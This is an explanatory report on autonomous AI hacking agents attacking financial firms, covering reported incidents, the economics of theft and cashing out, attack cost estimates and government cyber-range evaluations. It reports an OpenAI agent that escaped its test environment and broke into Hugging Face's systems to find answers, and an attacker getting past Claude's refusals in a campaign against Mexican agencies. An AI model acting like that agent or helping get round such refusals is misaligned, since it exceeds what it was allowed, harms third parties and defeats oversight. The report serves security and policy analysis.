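# Autonomous AI Hacking Agents and Financial Targets: What the Evidence Shows

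## What autonomous hacking agents are and what counts as a financial target

Autonomous hacking agents are AI systems that can do much of the work of breaking into a computer network without a person typing each command. Security firms build them to test defences, and criminals have started using them too. By late 2026, officials in two countries had linked such agents to attacks on financial firms. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea said in October that signs pointed to AI agents in at least some of that autumn's bank breaches (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). In November, the cybercrime centre of India's home ministry warned that criminals were using agents to get into financial systems and steal funds (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*). It is much less clear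 how independently the agents acted or how much the people behind them earned.

### From chatbot to agent

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. A chatbot consists of little more than the model. A person writes, the model replies, and nothing more happens until the person writes again. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, call this kind of system passive because it responds to prompts but does not pursue goals, keep a memory or act on the outside world without supervision.

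An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. If a login fails, for example, an agent can try possible solutions itself, while a chatbot would only list them. A person sets the goal, and the model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to propose the next action. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of its budget.

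A hacking agent therefore does not need a special kind of model. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, pointed out in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that developers had first trained the strongest models to write good code, not to look for weaknesses in it. The hacking ability came with the coding ability. What the surrounding software allows a model to do matters just as much. In the Bank for International Settlements paper *When machines attack*, Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) advise banks to assess the whole system and not the model alone, since time, computing power, permissions and outside access can turn a legitimate goal into a series of actions that crosses security boundaries.

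### Vulnerabilities, exploits and testing tools

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its set-up that an attacker could use, such as a programmer's mistake or a server left open to the internet. An exploit is working code or a procedure that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. Writing one took time and scarce skill, which used to protect many systems. Crisanto and colleagues report that earlier models could already find unknown flaws in complex software, but that the strongest models of 2026 are much better at turning flaws into working exploits. An intruder with a working exploit still has to choose a target, keep access and avoid detection.

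A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability from the machines where it is installed. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about has no patch and is called a zero-day vulnerability. Each patch also shows roughly where the weakness was, which helps anyone who wants to attack systems that have not been updated. Skilled people have long worked backwards from patches to find the flaws. The ESRB expects AI to shorten the time between a flaw's first use and its widespread, automated use from weeks to hours, but banks still have to test an update before installing it on a critical system.

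Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. A bank hires testers, agrees with them which systems they may attack, and receives a report on how far they got. Much of this work was slow and manual. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) describes tools that now automatically search for vulnerabilities and plan a route into the system.

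A security-testing tool has to work against real defences, so it can also work for a criminal. A test differs from an attack in having permission, which software cannot reliably verify. In a campaign against nine Mexican government agencies in the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic's model Claude asked for evidence of authorisation and refused some requests, but the attacker got past these refusals, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Criminals can also use tools that testers have published. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders using agentic penetration-testing software. India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, also found attackers using publicly available AI platforms for offensive security, according to Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026).

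### Three degrees of autonomy

News reports use "AI cyberattack" for anything from a well-written scam email to a break-in that no person supervised. Three terms help distinguish these cases.

In an AI-assisted attack, a person carries out the attack and uses AI for some of the tasks. For example, an attacker might have a chatbot polish a fraudulent email, then send it and handle the replies themselves, or use a model to help write an exploit. Google has reported finding an attacker with a zero-day exploit that its analysts believe was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

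In an agent-run attack, an AI agent does most of the technical work while a person sets the target and makes the main decisions. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, uses the phrase "AI agent babysitters" for hackers who work this way. JadePuffer, an extortion operation that the security firm Sysdig made public in July 2026, is a clear example. Early coverage, including The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026), said no human was directly steering the operation. The agent did do a large part of the work. It broke into a server, moved through the victim's network, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote its own ransom note. It also once recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds.

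Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, supplied the missing details within days, according to *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026). A person had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. The login details for the victim's database came from an earlier break-in, and someone had given them to the operation. These details don't contradict Sysdig's technical findings, but they place the case one degree lower in autonomy.

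In a fully autonomous attack, an AI agent carries out every step, from choosing the target to the final result, with no human decisions along the way. For example, someone might tell an agent to make money, and the agent would then pick a lender, break in and send the funds out on its own. As of February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had identified no reported real-world attack that a general-purpose AI system had run from end to end. The closest case it described was an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decision points.

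That changed in November, when Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Russian-speaking hackers had built a system of several agents that found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and ran them unattended. People built and started the system, but that will be true of any attack, and the definition concerns only the decisions made afterwards. A bigger limitation, as evidence about theft, is that the attack ended with access, apparently to French media, entertainment and education websites. Taking money from a bank would require further steps.

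An agent has also chosen its own victim without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a set of hacking exercises in an internal test. The agent escaped its test environment, inferred that the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into the company's systems. Crisanto and colleagues caution that OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power, so the episode is weak evidence of what a criminal could do with a public tool.

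Some real cases do not fit a single category. Crisanto and colleagues label the Mexican campaign AI-assisted and stress that a person directed it and broke into several of the agencies by hand. They also cite an estimate from the firm Gambit Security that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carried out 75% of the remote hacking activity, which sounds more like an agent-run attack. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers a finer scale for security tools, with six levels adapted from those that engineers use for self-driving cars. It places most tools of the time in the middle and treats full autonomy as an aspiration. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several more general scales. Public records of crimes rarely contain enough detail to distinguish six levels.

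"Automated" is a looser term than "autonomous", and people often confuse the two. The ESRB notes in a footnote that a fully automated attack need not be autonomous along the whole chain, since agents can work inside a pipeline that runs without human intervention. For example, a pipeline that works through a list of addresses someone typed in is automated, even though a person chose the victims.

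### What a thief could gain

Criminals can also target financial firms that aren't banks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026), the campaign in India had targeted non-bank lenders, digital lending platforms, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges. In a hypothetical scenario from the ESRB, thieves favour small and medium-sized banks, non-bank firms and cryptocurrency businesses because these combine weaker security with either easily moved assets or the power to start large transfers.

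Financial targets differ a good deal in what a thief gets from them and how hard it is to cash out. Cashing out means turning stolen access, data or balances into money the thief can keep and spend.

Customer data is the least direct route to cash. Park (2026) reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* that the records exposed in the Korean breaches held names, contact details and national identity numbers, but regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked. A criminal can sell such records, threaten the bank with their release, or use them for a later fraud. Some of the Korean data also covered incomes and loan limits, which can help a caller pass as the bank.

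Payment and disbursement systems are much closer to cash because they exist to send it, as loans, salaries and payments to suppliers. A thief who gains control of one can make it send money without having to steal a balance from anyone's account. The owner need not be a financial firm. In its *Advisories* entry of 20 November 2026, CERT-In reported unauthorised payments through technology companies that support government-linked payments and through platforms that pay vendors. It also warned that a payment can pass all the usual checks even when the business record behind it is false.

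Keeping the money after a bank transfer is difficult because the transfer leaves a trail, and a bank that notices in time may be able to freeze the money. Thieves therefore use mule accounts, which belong to other people who lend, rent or sell them. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026), money in the Indian cases went to mule accounts at various banks and was quickly moved on or withdrawn.

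Cryptocurrency firms hold the digital keys that control their customers' coins. Anyone who has the keys can move the coins, and there is usually no bank to reverse the transfer. Smart contracts are a related target that can be attacked without breaking into a firm. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency by fixed rules on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. If the rules contain a mistake, an outsider may be able to withdraw other people's money by using the program as written. The code is often public, so an agent can study it in advance. Cashing out still takes work, because investigators can trace coins on the ledger and the thief eventually has to exchange them for ordinary money. In the ESRB's scenario, which has no estimated likelihood, some cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt while most banks suffer only minor losses.

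Customers are the remaining target. Without breaking into the bank's systems, a criminal can persuade an account holder to approve a payment, or steal a password or wallet key from the customer's device. Data stolen from a bank can also help criminals target its customers. *South Korea Probes Suspected AI Role in Bank Breaches* (Abdullahi, 2026) linked the leaked Korean records to a higher risk of phishing, meaning messages that imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. Criminals who use AI for this kind of fraud often use it to write persuasive messages or produce a convincing voice, and the fraud may not involve a hacking agent.

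Extortion applies to all of these. A lender or an exchange that loses the use of its systems may pay to get them back, so an attacker can profit without taking money from customers' accounts.

### Four questions for the evidence

Claims about AI and financial crime tend to conflate several things, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each piece of evidence.

Controlled tests are the most direct evidence of whether AI agents can hack financial targets on their own, though a simulated network may lack the staff and alarms of a real bank.

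Evidence on whether criminals use autonomous hacking agents comes from AI companies that examine misuse of their own models and from investigators who find the tools, or traces of them, after a break-in. The agents' capability alone doesn't show that criminals use them, since a criminal with a cheaper method has little reason to change.

The hardest question to answer is usually how much of an attack ran without a person. A victim's records can show what an intruder did and how fast, but not who picked the victim or what happened on the attacker's side. MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, is also of little help. Crisanto and colleagues note that it covers individual techniques but does not yet capture an agent running an entire attack or choosing its target.

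Whether attackers took money is a separate question from whether they used AI, since a data breach may never earn anyone anything and a large theft may have involved no AI. CERT-In's November advisory describes both unauthorised payments and intrusions by AI agents, but it presents the intrusions by agents as findings from separate investigations, so the advisory does not establish that agents made the payments.

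## The economic case for and against criminal use

A financially motivated criminal has reason to use an AI agent if it brings in more than it costs and more than other crimes would. Whether it does depends on which part of the crime is hardest. Cheap agents should lead to much more theft if the hardest part is breaking in, but if it is cashing out, criminals could break into many more systems without getting much richer.

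### Cheap skill and smaller victims

Few people can break into a well-run network, and each can work on only a few victims at a time. Agents could ease this shortage. Crisanto and colleagues quote Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying AI can, in some circumstances, automate tasks that used to need a specialist, such as writing exploits. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on an earlier model's progress, which saved time and money. Agents can also run in parallel. A criminal who pays for ten at once needs no accomplices, who would want a share and might talk to the police.

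Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, worked out what this could do to the business of crime. They start from a choice that attackers have always faced. An attacker can put a lot of effort into one rich target, such as a bank, or use one crude method on millions of people. Doing both was almost never possible, because studying each victim took a person's time. They describe the value of an attack with a simple formula:

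value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit

The cost of developing an attack hardly depends on the number of victims. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but it is not a thousand times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular software and left the rest alone. The same reasoning explains why criminals use ordinary ransomware, which encrypts everything on a machine so that they can demand payment. It works on almost anyone, so they do not need to know anything about the victim.

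If a model searches for vulnerabilities, the cost falls and small groups of users can become worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw. They still considered this too expensive for a criminal, given how few people used each extension. The model also could not yet produce the exploits itself.

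Carlini and colleagues also looked at profit per victim, using half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional scanning tool found about half as many, with just under 70% correct. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. A stronger model read each employee's mail as a whole and worked out that one employee was having an affair, which no keyword search would have shown. An extortionist could use this ability to base each demand on what that victim most wanted to keep private. Processing all the mail this way would have cost several thousand dollars, but the researchers expected prices to keep falling.

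Mistakes matter less to a thief than to most businesses. If a model reports nonexistent flaws in 10% of cases, the attacker loses about 10% of the value and moves on. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise argues that, at scale, even a low success rate can be profitable if attempts are cheap enough. This holds best when the victims are unconnected. Repeated failures against a single bank may alert its staff, who can then fix the weakness before the next attempt.

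Carlini and colleagues expected little change in attacks on single, well-defended targets because models were then still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. That part of the paper is now out of date, and the improvement in models strengthens its general argument. But smaller firms were already common victims. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that at least one in five incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability, the step that agents could speed up most.

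### Why most possible attacks never happen

Security researchers have been predicting waves of attacks for decades, and many of the waves never came. Florêncio and Herley (2013), two researchers at Microsoft, tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* Most internet users ignored most security advice, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. The explanation they offer is that an attacker has to make a profit on average, over everyone attacked. In slightly simplified notation, the expected gain is:

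U = (1 − P) × Σ(pᵢ × Gᵢ) − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker gains if they do, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N people. The sum includes everyone the attacker targets, so failed attempts lower the average. P is the chance that someone else, usually the bank, stops the fraud after the victim has fallen for it. If banks stop 99% of fraudulent payments, the attacker gets 1% of the expected takings, however good the break-in was.

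Florêncio and Herley use the example of people whose bank password is their dog's name to show why an attack has to be profitable on average across all the accounts it tries. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. An attacker who knew which account it was could profit easily, but finding it means paying for the other 999,999 attempts. If a hundred attackers try this, they all reach the same account and have to share the money in it.

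AI could worsen this kind of competition, since rival criminals can use the same models and are likely to find many of the same weaknesses. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, describes early signs of saturation where criminals have adopted AI. Falling profit per unit pushes them to produce even more.

An attack also has to be more worthwhile than the alternatives. Florêncio and Herley mention a flaw in the PIN check on European payment cards. Thieves had little reason to exploit it, because European shops also accepted American cards that had no such check. Similarly, breaking into a bank with an agent might be profitable but still be a worse use of time for a fraudster who already makes a living by persuading people to send money.

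Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, divides the criminal's work into choosing a target, getting in, and turning access into money. Choosing is hard when good targets are rare. When one person in 100 is worth attacking, a criminal might use signs that identify a worthwhile victim correctly 90% of the time. When only one in 100,000 is worth attacking, the same signs are correct about 0.09% of the time. Herley therefore thought most people were safe from any attack that needed individual attention.

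AI agents weaken this part of the argument. Herley treated work on individual victims as impossible to automate, but having a language model read about a person or a company now costs very little. That reading does not help a thief get money out of a bank, which Herley considered much harder than it looks.

### Cashing out as a bottleneck

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that stealing bank passwords is a bad business. They start from an American rule that limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. If customers could easily make untraceable transfers that the bank could not reverse, dishonest ones could send their savings to themselves, report a theft and have the bank pay them back. Banks could not afford to offer this protection unless such transfers were difficult, and they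 are just as difficult for a thief with a stolen password.

Thieves need mules because banks can reverse transfers from stolen accounts. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from a stolen account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 by irreversible payment. When the victim complains, the bank restores the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule, who now owes $8,100. If the mule cannot pay, the bank bears the loss. Either way, the mule's account soon becomes useless to the thief, who has to find another mule.

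Mules seem to have been much scarcer than stolen logins. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2010 Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each mule. One network of infected computers was collecting about 300,000 bank logins a year, while most mules handled a single transfer of just under $10,000. Sellers offered stolen logins for 5% of the account balance or less, though they would have had no reason to give up the other 95% if they could have emptied the accounts themselves.

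The prices are weaker evidence than they look because they are asking prices from anonymous sellers, many of whom were cheats. Florêncio and Herley knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale. Reversed payments are better evidence. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organisations that the journalist Brian Krebs had documented. The thieves tried to take about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of it. The thieves kept at most a fifth of the total, before paying the mules.

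Criminals also seem to have preferred accounts that were easy to move money out of. According to *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), also by Florêncio and Herley, 40% of phishing sites in 2007 targeted PayPal, which people use to pay strangers. The four largest American investment firms held trillions of dollars but together attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks. Florêncio and Herley conclude that a small fall in stolen accounts would not reduce fraud, because thieves would still have more accounts than they could empty. By the same reasoning, if AI agents increased the number of stolen accounts, fraud would not rise.

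According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs disputed part of this, pointing out that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear such losses themselves. His objection is about who bears the losses, not whether mules are scarce. The argument's age is a greater problem, because it rests on American consumer accounts from roughly 2007 to 2011, and faster payments may since have given banks less time to reverse a transfer. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes the same pattern in other kinds of online crime, where accounts and infrastructure are cheap but ways of getting paid are scarce and slow to expand. The research it reviews also predates AI agents.

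Some crimes avoid the bottleneck. Extortion victims authorize the payment themselves, so no bank has a reason to reverse it, and Carlini and colleagues note that ransomware gangs already have well-developed tools for collecting. Cryptocurrency theft also avoids it, at least until the thief wants to convert the proceeds into ordinary money. Smart contracts are unusual because researchers have measured both the cost of an attack and the amount it takes.

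Agents might also help recruit and manage mules, which mostly involves writing persuasive messages. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* assumes that criminals will automate the money-making stage along with the others. But a mule account still needs a person who has passed a bank's identity checks, and no model can produce those people in bulk.

### What a full attack costs

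The most widely cited prices come from economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. The same attack would cost about a fifth as much with other leading models of the time, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap ones such as DeepSeek. Another BIS paper, by Crisanto and colleagues, repeats the highest and lowest figures.

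AI companies charge for each token, or short piece of a word, that a model reads or writes. Aldasoro and colleagues assume that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* gives the price of Mythos Preview as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those prices, an attack would cost $2,500 if the model only read and $12,500 if it only wrote. The published range of $5,000 to $10,000 corresponds to a model that writes between a quarter and three-quarters of the tokens.

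This estimate covers only use of the model, not the attacker's time, servers, failed attempts or cashing out. The 100 million tokens match the limit per attempt in a British government test on a simulated company network. Aldasoro and colleagues reproduce the test's results, and Crisanto and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. If each failure cost as much as a success, each success would cost roughly $8,300 to $16,700 in total.

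A human expert would need an estimated 14 to 20 hours for the same test. Spread over 20 hours, $5,000 to $10,000 comes to $250 to $500 an hour. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, made a similar calculation in April and concluded that an expert would be cheaper, faster and more reliable. At a fifth of the price, the rate would be $50 to $100 an hour, which changes the comparison. The comparison also depends on a criminal being able to find and trust such an expert, which is difficult according to the case for adoption.

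The $50 to $100 figure is a price for tokens, and Aldasoro and colleagues do not show that DeepSeek could finish the attack. A weaker model might need many more tokens or never succeed. The figure becomes more realistic as cheap models improve. Many cheap models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's supervision. Crisanto and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability. On that estimate, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

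Criminals may also pay less than the list price. Subscriptions to Claude Code, which carried out much of the Mexican campaign, start at around $20 a month. The BIS figures are therefore best read as a rough guide to how much computing an attack needs, and they leave out the costs that matter most in Florêncio and Herley's argument.

### A worked example

A short formula brings the two arguments together:

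expected return = chance of success × sum reached × share kept − cost

The sum reached is the money the thief could move after a successful break-in. The share kept is what remains after banks reverse payments and helpers take their cut. All the values in this table are invented.

| Case | Chance of success | Sum reached | Share kept | Cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the work | 10% | $200,000 | 20% | $5,000 | −$1,000 |
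| An agent does the work | 10% | $200,000 | 20% | $500 | +$3,500 |
| An agent attacks a smaller victim | 10% | $30,000 | 20% | $500 | +$100 |
| An agent does the work, but little money gets away | 10% | $200,000 | 2% | $500 | −$100 |

Cutting the cost by nine-tenths makes an unprofitable crime profitable. It also lowers the smallest sum worth attacking from $250,000 to $25,000, which is Carlini and colleagues' point about smaller victims. If the sum stays at $200,000, the agent needs to succeed only once in 80 attempts to break even. The last row shows that these gains can disappear if criminals keep only a small share of what they steal, and banks can reduce that share by checking or delaying outgoing payments.

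The share kept may also fall as the number of attacks rises. Suppose the thief has 40 mule accounts, and each can pass on $10,000 before a bank freezes it. The thief can then keep at most $400,000. A hundred attempts by an agent produce ten break-ins on average and give access to $2 million, of which the thief keeps $400,000, or 20%. After $50,000 in costs, the profit is $350,000. A thousand attempts give access to $20 million, but the thief still keeps only $400,000, or 2%, and loses $100,000 after $500,000 in costs.

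In this example, a sensible thief would stop at about a hundred attempts. Cheap agents make the crime worth committing, and the supply of mule accounts limits how large it can grow, so both arguments can be right about the same crime. The example leaves out the risk of prison, which probably rises with every attempt and every mule who could inform on the thief.

### What each argument predicts

If a shortage of skill has been holding criminals back, break-ins and stolen money should rise together as agents spread. The average victim should get smaller, and attackers should start using flaws in obscure software that they used to ignore. More of the people behind competent attacks should turn out to have little technical background. Extortion demands should be more closely tailored to each victim.

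If cashing out is the bottleneck, break-ins should rise much faster than losses. Breaches would expose a lot of data, but little money would go missing, and banks would stop or recover much of what thieves tried to move. Stolen logins should become cheaper relative to the balances behind them, while money mules should be able to charge larger commissions. Criminals using agents should also move towards extortion and cryptocurrency.

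If simple fraud already pays well enough, criminals should be slow to adopt agents even after tests show the agents work. They would use AI mainly to write messages and imitate voices, and most losses would still come from customers tricked into paying.

Thefts by bank transfer are a better test of the two arguments than cryptocurrency thefts, which could rise either because AI makes hacking skill easier to get or because stolen money is hard to move through banks. If scarce skill has been the main limit on theft, losses by bank transfer should grow even after banks recover what they can. If the main limit is cashing out, there should be many more attempts but little change in what thieves keep.

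## Controlled tests of whether agents can break into systems

The case for criminals adopting agents depends on whether agents can break in reliably, which researchers can test under controlled conditions. The newest results come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before and after their release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. Before April 2026, no model had completed even AISI's much easier simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

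### How the tests work

Researchers mostly use three designs, which measure different parts of an attack.

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions. The organiser hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a program or website, and anyone who produces the flag has proved they got in. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. A computer can mark the answers, so testers can run a model on dozens of puzzles many times. However, whoever attempts a puzzle knows that it has a solution.

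Exploit-writing benchmarks give a model software with a known vulnerability and require it to produce a working exploit. They isolate the step that used to require the scarcest skill, but they don't test whether the model can find the vulnerability or do what an intruder does after getting in.

A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The agent is given a starting point and a distant goal, such as controlling a company's most sensitive systems, and must work out the steps in between. Ranges come closest to a real break-in because the agent must plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. They are also expensive to build, so a typical result is based on about ten attempts at a single network.

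### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, and the machines run automated protection software. The agent starts on a machine connected to the network but has no login. It is told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

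AISI's Zero Energy range does not have the weak route that AISI had deliberately left for the agent to find in earlier ranges. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time. But models solved it the first time AISI used it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut off the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a perfect score is unlikely to be luck. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

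Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier range. Banks tend to be good at fixing known weaknesses, but an agent that can find new ones is a threat even to a network with no known flaws.

A mistake in the set-up made the test easier than AISI intended. It gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start, which put them roughly in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. AISI therefore cannot tell how well the models would have done from outside, and the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. Zorz also reports that AISI turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the machines were missing recent updates.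 AISI still regards the result as a minimum, because better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack with Claude Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, which is about 30 to 60 times GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, even though Zero Energy is a harder network. No completed run failed, so failures added nothing to the cost. Anthropic has also cut its prices. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the new models at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

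### What the public versions allow

A criminal with an ordinary account could not simply repeat this test. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and that the company then launched it with tighter safeguards and extra checks on anyone who wants broader access. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. One criterion for that level is being able to devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its test results consistent with the rating.

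Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, the previous public version, Fable 5.1, used one system to screen all requests and a second model to decide whether to block those that looked related to hacking. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Anthropic considers it extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get past these safeguards.

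Test scores describe what a model can do for someone who has approved access or has defeated the safeguards. They are a better guide to what criminals can do with open-weight models, which run outside the developer's control. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation from July, compares how well the Chinese model and others turn a given vulnerability into an exploit. If the best open-weight models are still four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

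AISI has not yet run models from other companies on Zero Energy, so the result does not show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google.

### Results on the earlier ranges

AISI's first two ranges were small, undefended networks that the agent already had access to. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for the leading models of spring 2026. These results appear here beside those for Zero Energy.

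| Range | Planted route | Defences | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | None | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | None | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | Automated protection, no security staff | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose all 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard and failing any one ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 96.3% of the time then finishes three times in ten. Raising its success rate per step to 98.4% doubles its chance of finishing to six in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often try again, but the calculation helps explain how models could go from never completing a range to completing it regularly within a few months.

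The scores for Mythos Preview come from a later version than the one AISI tested in April. The later version did better and was the first to complete Cooling Tower. A developer can therefore change a model's hacking ability considerably without renaming it, so two scores published under one name may describe different versions.

Results also depend on the token budget. AISI expected recent models to get further on The Last Ones with more than the 100 million tokens it allowed per attempt. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens may therefore be able to complete a range that an agent failed to complete on a fixed budget.

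### Measuring progress in hours of human work

Ranges are too few to show a trend, so AISI measures the pace of progress with its shorter, self-contained tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and attacks on websites. The average pass rates at the expert level were:

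- GPT-5.5: 71.4%
- Mythos Preview: 68.6%
- GPT-5.4: 52.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 48.6%

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on these tasks but completed The Last Ones half as often. Skill at puzzles may not fully carry over to a long attack, but each model had only ten attempts on the range, so the difference could also be due to chance.

To turn such scores into a measure of progress, AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the whole suite and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is called the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, which refers to how long the tasks take an expert, not how long the model worked.

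AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated d at 8 months, which implies that the horizon nearly triples in a year. By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate for the period since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which implies that the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year.

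Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that estimate implied. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview appeared roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5, yet it solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

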